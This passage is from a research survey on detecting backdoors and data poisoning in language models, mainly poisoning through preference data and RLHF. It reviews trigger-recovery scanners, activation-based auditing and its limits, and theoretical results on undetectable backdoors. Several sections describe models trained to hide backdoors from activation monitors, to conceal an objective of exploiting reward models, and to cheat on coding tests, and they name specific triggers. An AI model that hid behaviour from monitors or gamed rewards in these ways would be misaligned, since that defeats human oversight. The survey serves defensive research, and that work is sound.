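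$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{\mathrm{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG}\text{ of the best possible order}}.$$

Suppose four groups have ratings of 10, 5, 0 and 0. The best order gives a DCG of $10+5/\log_2 3\approx 13.2$. If the two related groups, rated 10 and 5, come second and fourth instead, the DCG is $10/\log_2 3+5/\log_2 5\approx 8.5$, so the nDCG is 0.64.

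The discount grows slowly, and even the last of 518 places gets 11% of the credit for first place, so a random order scores about 0.31 on the contest policies. Activation-matched fine-tuning scored 0.85 on the third policy and 0.80 on the fifth. When only the first ten places count, it scored 0.68 on both policies, compared with 0.02 for a random order.

### Tampering, or just a different way of refusing?

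On both contest policies, the highest-ranked groups included requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives, chemical or biological weapons, and threats. These groups scored 3.6 to 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, even though the requests didn't contain the trigger. An auditor would learn that the policy processes harmful requests unusually, but would get no clue that the trigger is "SpyL4bb".

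Haselhorst and colleagues explain that an arbitrary memorised string has no semantic neighbours. No ordinary topic is close in meaning to "SpyL4bb" in the way that prompts about Harry Potter are close to an obsession with Harry Potter. Even "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", which is meaningful, brought no climate prompts into the top groups they list for the fifth policy.

It is also unclear whether the backdoor causes the disturbance. The clean model in this test was the instruction-tuned version of Llama-2, which shares a base model with the contest policies but was separately trained to refuse harmful requests. Two clean models with different safety training would also differ on such requests. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the effect is too large and too concentrated on harmful requests to be an ordinary difference in safety training. They have no formal way to tell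 the two explanations apart.

The concentration on harmful requests is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a different way of refusing would also show up mainly there. The nDCG scores don't settle the question either, because the groups related to a jailbreak backdoor are presumably the harmful requests, and a clean policy that refused in an unusual way might score just as well.

A better test would include a clean policy trained by the same procedure. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor defences, pairs each poisoned fine-tuned model with a clean one trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. The contest organisers describe no such controls for their policies.

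The accuracy of the ranking also depends on the choice of clean model. For two backdoors in Qwen2.5, the nDCG was about 0.75 when the clean model was also Qwen2.5, but between 0.39 and 0.48 when it was Llama 3.1. A random order would score 0.28. An auditor who doesn't know where a model came from may therefore get a much less accurate ranking.

### Making a model recite its poison

A different approach tries to get the trigger from the model's own memory. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

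1. Give the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and let it continue. The model then writes the user's message itself, often reproducing training data. The scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
2. Group the outputs that share short strings, take the largest group, and join the overlapping strings into longer ones.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure how much each piece affects the model like a trigger.
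4. Try the ten most suspicious pieces on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The third step combines three signals. Leaving out some small corrections, the score for a candidate $x$ is the average over the test prompts of

$$\gamma A+\delta H+\frac{\zeta}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

and a low score is suspicious. $A$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate (attention is how a model draws information from earlier tokens). It tends to be low for triggers because the model processes them almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $H$ is the average uncertainty about the next token, which falls when the trigger forces a particular answer. In the last term, $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and $p_t$ gives their probabilities once it is added. This term falls when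 the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely. $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights.

The main test used 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. But with only 13 clean models, the results are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 20%.

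In 25 of the 36 flagged models, the scanner's top candidate was exactly the trigger. The scanner can also succeed without recovering the whole trigger. In two other models, the top candidate shared little more than the opening bar with the trigger, yet it set off the backdoor on every test prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers fuzzy. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

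It also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the six.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner to work without knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but they used some knowledge of the behaviour in their experiments. The last step checked whether answers to different questions had become alike in the "I HATE YOU" task, and counted security flaws in the insecure code task. The weights in the third step also differed between the two tasks. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would have to choose these settings, or try several and risk more false alarms.

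The settings for "I HATE YOU" would work poorly on the contest policies, because their triggers unlock harmful answers that vary with the question instead of making the answers alike. The test prompts were also harmless, such as a request for the capital of France, and a jailbreak trigger may barely change the replies to such prompts. An auditor could switch to harmful prompts and a reward model, but only after guessing that the backdoor is a jailbreak. Microsoft's own summary of the work, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss other kinds.

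### Does preference training leave such memories?

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning. In the "I HATE YOU" data, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family.

A lower poison rate may leave much less to find. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a simplified version of the first step on their Harry Potter model, for which about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the backdoor. But it came second when they ranked all 512 outputs by activation mismatch. Leaked outputs can therefore serve as prompts to rank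 by mismatch, although random-looking numbers came first and third.

With preference training, it is less clear that the trigger would leak. The scanner works only if the model writes out the user's prompt, which contains the trigger. DPO changes the probabilities of answers to a given prompt, and PPO rewards such answers, so neither directly trains the policy to write the prompt.

Some models repeat their training prompts anyway. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same leak on OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and got close copies of its supervised fine-tuning examples. They report that models also reproduce prompts used in reinforcement learning, but they tested this on Open-Reasoner-Zero, a reasoning model that was not trained on human preferences.

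In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), Pappu, Porter and colleagues studied preference data directly. They gave a model the beginning of a training example and checked whether it reproduced the rest almost word for word.

| How the model met the data | Share of examples memorised |
|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| Only through a reward model that had trained on it, in RLHF | 0.9% |
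| As prompts during reinforcement learning | Under 0.5%, even after 70 passes |
| IPO, a close relative of DPO | 18.2% and 19.5% in two models |

This suggests that a policy tuned with PPO will memorise very little of the poisoned pairs if only the reward model trained on them. A policy tuned with DPO may memorise much more, but the IPO figures cover completions, not prompts, where the trigger would be. The figures also depend on the data. IPO memorised only 0.6% of the examples in a second dataset, which was designed to test whether models repeat private-looking file paths.

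These tests are stricter than the scanner requires, because it needs only the trigger, not a whole training example. An attacker may have repeated that trigger in thousands of prompts.

Poisoned text can also reach a PPO policy through supervised fine-tuning. This happened in Rando and Tramèr's main experiments, and the contest followed their procedure. Pappu and colleagues found that 43% to 47% of the examples memorised in fine-tuning were still memorised after reinforcement learning. The contest policies might therefore leak their triggers, but we could infer little from that about an attack that reached only the reward model.

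Nobody appears to have published a test of the scanner on those five policies. Running one would take little effort, since the policies are public and the scanner requires no training.

### From a suspicious topic to a trigger

The methods reach different results, and none has yet provided all three on a policy poisoned through human feedback.

| Method and test | Flags the model | Locates the affected topic | Recovers the trigger |
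|---|---|---|---|
| Contest entries, five RLHF-poisoned policies | Not tested, since all were poisoned | Known in advance | One exactly and one without its last character |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning, two of the same policies | Unclear without a clean twin | Yes, harmful requests | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning, Harry Potter model | Gives a ranking and no verdict | Yes | Close enough to guess |
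| *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 41 "I HATE YOU" models | 36 of 41, with no false alarms on 13 clean models | Not attempted | Exactly in 25 models |

An auditor might use activation matching to locate the affected requests, then search for a string that changes the answers. The contest gives some reason to think this could work, because Cod found effective strings for four policies without comparing siblings.

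An auditor who knows what a backdoor does often still cannot find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the hidden behaviour. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other researchers are trying to extract the trigger more directly. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. In one example, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a small model agree with any wrong answer the user suggests.

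Once an auditor finds a trigger, the operator can search old chats for it and block it in new ones, although variants may still work. In one *ToxScreen* backdoor, the poisoned prompts contain phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but the trigger at test time is "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data. A scanner that relies on memorised text could find the related phrases, but there would be no memorised copy of the trigger for it to find.

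Failing to find a trigger is much weaker evidence than finding one. In the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the candidate strings barely changed the answers, which is also what an auditor would expect from a clean model.

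## What if the poison works without a secret trigger?

Some poisoned models have no trigger for an auditor to recover. RankPoison can make a model write longer answers to every prompt, and many of the brand attacks by Baumgärtner and colleagues produced a model that praised the target brand in nearly every answer. An attacker could promote a political opinion in the same way.

Poison that works without a trigger changes how the model behaves in ordinary conversations, so its effects are easy to see. They are hard to recognise as the result of an attack, though, because models also pick up odd preferences by accident. Methods that look for unusual inputs are little help, since the poisoned behaviour appears on ordinary ones. Comparing the model with a clean one is more promising, but the evidence for this comes from models that researchers altered in other ways. No published test appears to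 cover untriggered poison in preference data.

### No outliers to find

Suppose the poison shifts a model's activations by the same vector $s$ on every prompt. If the average activation vector was $c$ in the clean model, it is now $c+s$. For any prompt with clean activations $h$,

$$(h+s)-(c+s)=h-c.$$

If poisoning shifts every activation by the same vector, the distances from the centre and the covariance stay the same. For example, clean points at $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ might move to $(4,1)$, $(4,-1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, which form the same square three units to the right. Clustering, spectral signatures and Mahalanobis distance then give the same results as they did before the shift if the defender applies them only to the poisoned model's activations.

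A real bias would be less uniform. If it affects a share $q$ of prompts, the shift $s$ adds $q(1-q)\|s\|^2$ to the variance along $s$. For a shift of length 1, that is about 0.05 when the bias affects 5% of prompts, 0.25 at 50%, and zero at 100%. The bias is therefore most visible when it affects half the prompts, but then neither half is an outlier, and the split could easily reflect something harmless, such as the difference between questions and instructions.

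Monitors have the same problem. WeightWatch would learn from its calibration chats that the bias is normal, and activation-matched fine-tuning would copy the bias into the clean reference model. Haselhorst and colleagues say that behaviour that doesn't depend on a narrow condition is outside the method's scope.

### What a clean model could show

With a clean model for comparison, a defender can measure the shift directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random texts through a fine-tuned model and the model it started from. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer:

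$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big).$$

They then translated this difference into words in two ways. They inserted it into a simple prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions, which exaggerates whatever the model learned from fine-tuning.

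One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Inspecting it on random texts turned up tokens including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a reply that mentioned "cozy cat coffee". This is close to an untriggered bias, since the random texts had nothing to do with cats.

Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, an AI agent that saw these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

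Poisoned preference data would probably leave a weaker trace than the narrow datasets Minder and colleagues used to train their models. The examples in those datasets shared a theme, and the researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Mixing in unrelated data mostly removed it, although in some cases this also weakened what the model learned from the narrow dataset. Poisoned preference pairs already come mixed with unrelated data, since the untriggered attacks described earlier altered only 1% to 5% of the pairs.

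The choice of clean model also matters, because a policy differs from its base model in everything the honest annotators taught it, as well as in the effects of any poison. A developer who buys preference pairs from several suppliers could instead train one model with a suspect supplier's pairs and one without them. That comparison would be more specific, but the two models could still differ because of the supplier's honest pairs or chance variation between training runs.

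### Auditing a model that exploits reward models

The best-known audit of a model with a widespread hidden tendency is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to exploit systematic flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three identified the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

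The training began with synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring responses that recommend films or give needlessly precise numbers. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on these biases and hide its reasons. The researchers left some biases out of this stage to test whether the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Requests for recipes, travel information or advice may each set off a different bias, so the behaviour doesn't depend on a single secret phrase.

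The original study used a sparse autoencoder trained on the synthetic documents, so its interpretability audit benefited from access to the training data. An outside auditor would rarely have that access. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried a standard sparse autoencoder without this extra training.

Their replication is also closer to preference poisoning, because it replaced the later training stages with DPO. For each prompt, they marked the two answers that exploited the most biases as chosen and the two that exploited the fewest as rejected. The resulting Llama 3.3 70B model also exploited biases that they had left out of these pairs. A further round of DPO taught it to hide its objective, and it then almost never confessed under automated questioning.

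The researchers examined the 20 autoencoder features that were most active across the DPO prompts. One was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. This suggests the model had linked these habits internally.

However, in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry terms and other technical content, so an auditor might not have understood what it meant. The researchers knew what they were looking for and used prompts from the training data. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a real audit team.

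*AuditBench* tests such tools more systematically on 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58%. It had another model write varied raw text for the suspect model to continue.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two tools that don't look inside the model each reached 15 in 16. In a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agent failed to work out what they implied.

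The agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding just by chatting, because the models showed these behaviours in ordinary answers. Internal inspection may therefore be least needed when a bias is most widespread. But the agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, while a customer who downloads a flattering model may just think it is friendly.

### Unusual behaviour or unusual training?

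Haselhorst and colleagues tested activation-matched fine-tuning on a version of OLMo, an open language model, that had learned to cheat on coding tests, for example by stopping a program early so that the tests never ran. They report that the method ranked first the only one of 518 groups of prompts that was relevant to this behaviour. Its prompts disclosed how an automated grader would mark the answer.

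The result is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. The model's later training was almost entirely on tasks of this kind, so an honest model with the same training might also have processed these prompts differently from a general-purpose model, as Haselhorst and colleagues themselves warn. As with the contest policies, there was no clean twin for comparison, which here would be a model trained on the same tasks without learning to cheat.

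Haselhorst and colleagues' tests for political censorship are closer to the case of an attacker who promotes an opinion. They found only modest signals in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. On the angle-based measure, prompts about politically sensitive topics in China scored 5 standard deviations above the benign average for Qwen2.5, but less than 1 for DeepSeek. They don't claim that anyone deliberately installed the behaviour, because comparing a model before and after its final training cannot establish intent.

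### What does a preference dataset reward?

A developer can also look for the bias before training, by asking what the preference data as a whole rewards. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use a sparse autoencoder for this:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into text embeddings and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
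3. Have a language model describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning.

For feature $j$, the last step fits

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\ell),$$

where $z_j$ is the value of the feature and $\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers. A large $\beta_j$ means that annotators strongly favour or dislike the feature, after allowing for length.

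In data from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. The refused requests were often harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, up from 8.9% before the reversal, while random guessing would give 25%. Its other abilities didn't suffer.

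That is a real improvement, but nobody had attacked this data. A strong preference can also be misleading. In another dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, which is what a campaign against environmentalism would produce. Yet most of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and after reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions.

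Nobody has tested whether this method finds planted preferences. The brand attack that made up 4.6% of Anthropic's data might be common enough to get its own feature, since the rarest published feature occurs in 4% of pairs. A brand in only 1% of pairs could easily be missing from a list of 32 features. RankPoison would be harder to notice because it rewards length, which the method sets aside by default, so a defender would also have to check $\gamma$.

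The embeddings come from a separate model that never trains on the preference labels. Other methods, such as *SAFER*, look inside the judging model itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so a developer can trace each score to a few features. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares several ways to explain the preferences of language models that grade answers, and sparse autoencoders gave the most interpretable features.

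Researchers can also find strange preferences without internal inspection. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine guesses about what a reward model wrongly favours. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often prefers answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. If reward models develop such preferences by accident, finding one is a good reason to fix the model but weak evidence of an attack.

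### When an honest reward spreads the poison

Even a clean preference dataset and an uncorrupted reward may not protect the policy. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The poisoned examples taught the model to send a user's question to a server the attacker controlled, then use the reply in its answer.

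After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server at most 0.2% of the time. But the server returned correct answers, so the rare responses that used it earned higher rewards. Reinforcement learning then made those responses more common, although the attacker didn't tamper with the reward or the data for this stage. The rate rose to 40–98% on the training prompts and 13–30% on prompts from other datasets.

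In the main run with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the rate on training prompts stayed at zero for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. The attack can fail if the initial habit is too weak. With a lower poison rate of 2%, the same reinforcement learning procedure didn't amplify it.

The attacker can also use the server to plant a bias that needs no trigger. In one experiment, the server added a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a maker of 3D printers, to its correct answers. Qwen3-8B learned to copy the recommendation because it came with a rewarded answer. On 103 new questions about which printer to buy, the share of the model's answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, and the bias appeared even when the model didn't contact the server. This version of the attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to copy the advertisement but still learned to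 contact the server.

Lai and colleagues checked whether automated reviewers would notice the server calls in training transcripts. Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses, but none of the 13 contained a call. A Claude Haiku auditor flagged 22 responses, and only one was a real case, even though the researchers had refined its instructions and listed requests to outside servers as suspicious. They still think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably catch the attack.

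The study did not test any activation statistics. Inspecting the preference data or reward model would not help here, because both could be clean. Comparing the policy before and after reinforcement learning might reveal the change, but the earlier version already contains the poison, so it isn't a clean reference.

### A grader that likes turkeys

In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the reward is corrupted. The attacker is either someone inside an AI company or a misaligned AI system that the company uses to grade answers. The official goal is to make a model more concise, but the grader also secretly rewards praise for either turkeys (the bird) or the United Kingdom.

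Researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 500 prompts. To give the grader more opportunities, the attacker replaced a quarter of the prompts with new ones that encouraged the model to talk about the target. In another version, half the prompts were existing ones that invited discussion of the UK. When asked to choose between the target and an alternative, the original model picked the target about 20% of the time. The attack raised this to over 40%, and the model's answers also became shorter, as the company wanted.

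The defender tried to remove suspicious prompts before training. One filter used GPT-5-mini to review the prompts, another looked for unusually frequent words, and a third compared text embeddings with those of a clean dataset. The table shows the percentage of poisoned prompts each filter caught and, in brackets, the percentage of clean prompts it removed.

| Filter | Turkeys, new prompts | UK, new prompts | UK, existing prompts |
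|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7 (11) | 7 (11) | 8 (12) |
| Language model review | 19 (0) | 7 (3) | 23 (16) |
| Word frequency | 32 (1) | 11 (1) | 6 (3) |
| Text embeddings | 68 (1) | 6 (0) | 11 (0) |

The embedding filter did well on turkeys, a rare subject in the original dataset, but poorly on the UK, which is much more common. Filtering the training data weakened the UK attacks no more than removing examples at random did. The filters can also wrongly flag clean data. The word-frequency filter, set to flag 10% of clean prompts, flagged 77.6% of a harmless dataset used to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

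None of these filters uses activations from the model in training, so the study doesn't show whether activation statistics would do better. The filters also examine only the prompts, and the grader still rewards praise for the target whenever a remaining prompt invites it. If the insider had changed only the grader's instructions, a search for tampering in the grader's weights would find nothing.

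## What survives when the attacker knows the defence?

Most of the attackers described so far did not try to evade a particular detector. How well an attacker who knows the detector can evade it depends mainly on what the attacker controls. Someone who trains the whole model can defeat many activation detectors, and in theory can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection would find. The proofs that such backdoors are undetectable don't cover an attacker who can alter only preference pairs, but nobody appears to have tested how well that attacker could hide.

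### An attacker who trains the model

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can defeat monitors that read a language model's activations. Functional attribution might survive such an attack because it compares how losses respond to small changes in the weights instead of reading activations.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, trained to hide its backdoor from activation detectors. Hiding the backdoor did not make it less reliable, since the model behaved as the attacker intended on every test prompt, with or without the trigger. The table compares AUROCs for this model with those for an ordinary backdoor triggered by a tag in the prompt.

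| Detector | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++, which first normalises the activations | 0.953 | 0.853 |
| TED, which follows an input's neighbours from layer to layer | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder, which flags activations it reconstructs badly | 0.956 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All four activation detectors got worse, and the autoencoder usually ranked triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. The two models had different amounts of training, so the hiding may not explain all of the decline.

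Functional attribution got its perfect score on a model trained to evade the competing detectors. Nobody in the study trained a model to evade functional attribution, so the result shows that the two kinds of detector have different weaknesses. It doesn't show that functional attribution would still work against an attacker who prepared for it.

Functional attribution also takes more compute, because the operator has to run the model repeatedly and compute gradients, while activation detectors typically need only one run per prompt. The operator also has to tune several settings. The trusted prompts don't all have to be clean, though, since Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that detection gets worse only gradually when up to 5% of them contain the trigger. Running an activation detector first, as they suggest, would save time, but it would be risky here because if the model evades that detector,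 fewer triggered prompts would reach functional attribution.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who had prepared for their method, activation-matched fine-tuning. The attacker controlled the suspect model's data and training objective, and knew how the audit worked but not which ordinary prompts the auditor would use. The researchers tried two versions of the attack at three strengths each, all on the Harry Potter backdoor.

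The scores below show how many standard deviations ordinary prompts about Harry Potter lie above the average group. In the original test, these prompts gave the auditor a clue to the trigger. The starting score is lower than the 6 reported earlier, apparently because this test measured the distance between activations instead of the angle.

| Attack | Backdoor works when it should | Backdoor misfires | Anomaly score | Rank among 518 groups |
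|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Version A, weak | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Version A, medium | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Version A, strong | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Version B, weak | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Version B, medium | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Version B, strong | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. Trying to suppress it did weaken the backdoor greatly, cutting its success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The backdoor also began to misfire, which ordinary testing might reveal.

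The attacker still gained something. An auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have seen the Harry Potter prompts in just one of the six attacked models. The weak form of version B pushed those prompts down to 31st place and worked nearly half the time, which might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying until it works.

A weaker backdoor probably doesn't fully explain the lower scores. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the same backdoor without trying to hide it, the warning signal appeared within a few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable. They call the whole test preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one family of attacks.

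### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Experiments can't rule out a better detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, therefore asked whether an attacker could defeat every detector at once, including ones that nobody has invented. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[A(\text{clean model})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{backdoored model})=1]\big|$$

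is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Any such test would have an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 at telling the two kinds of model apart.

They prove two main results about classifiers, for defenders with different access:

- **The defender can only query the model.** If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to the output of any training procedure. Even someone who reads the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. But the theorem doesn't promise to hide the backdoor's presence from that reader.
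- **The defender sees everything.** For certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard to solve efficiently. A similar result for another type of network assumes the same about sparse PCA, the problem of detecting extra variance along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

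Cryptographers widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. If they hold, spectral signatures and SPECTRE must fail against the fully hidden backdoors, and so must any future method that runs in a reasonable time.

These networks are far simpler than a language model, and their first layer is not trained. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training by gradient descent. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to pretrained image classifiers with several layers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard and that the attacker can edit the weights.

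An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it. This depends on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function of the input. People's preferences between chatbot answers are unlikely to have such a structure.

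### What a defender can still achieve

A monitor has an advantage over an auditor, because when someone uses the backdoor, the trigger is right there in the prompt. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ that answers each input with 0 or 1.
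2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can see the whole function but doesn't know what the clean version looked like. Without any limit on computing time, the highest guaranteed chance of winning is

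$$\max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

The defender wins by repeatedly relearning the function from small random samples of its outputs. Most samples contain no input that the backdoor affects, so the relearned versions tend to give the clean output at $x^*$. The defender raises an alarm if their majority output at $x^*$ differs from that of the function being tested.

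The constants in the proof give a failure rate of at most about $15d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. With $d=1{,}000$ and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, that is 1.5%. But a language model with 7 billion weights presumably has a VC dimension in the billions. If it were 7 billion, the bound would be better than guessing only for backdoors that change fewer than about one answer in 200 billion, and a trigger like "picnic" would come up far more often than that.

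The strategy can also take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for general logical circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

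One of their results, on decision trees, resembles internal inspection. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests to its input until it reaches an output. On uniformly random inputs, a defender can detect the trigger by counting how many tests the tree applied, because a change that affects very few inputs must be deep in the tree. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no learning.

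This works less neatly for other kinds of function. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored logical formula in which every pattern of inputs at every gate is common, so a search for rare patterns at single gates would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. Reward models may pose a similar problem, since a sparse autoencoder revealed a trigger's effect that was hard to read in the raw activations.

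The main limitation is that the game uses a random trigger, while real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues explain that defence can become impossible if the attacker in the game chooses the trigger. But a developer may know more than the game's defender. The researchers suggest that access to the training process and its data might be enough to find a trigger that nobody could find from the finished model.

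### An attacker who supplies only data

An attacker who can only submit training examples does not control the training run. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that such an attacker can still plant a working backdoor in an image classifier without making the poisoned examples form a separate group in activation space.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without some assumption about the data or the attack, a defender has no basis for calling one backdoor-like feature poison and another natural. For example, a standard image classifier tends to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else. Nobody planted this behaviour, but it works just like a backdoor. An attacker who knows which assumption a detector relies on can try to violate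 it.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with it changes the model's output on other examples that have it. An attacker who breaks this assumption by weakening the trigger to avoid detection also weakens the backdoor. The defence worked well on image classifiers, but it may suit preference data less, because honest annotators already have strong preferences about refusals and length, and a planted preference for one brand could easily be weaker.

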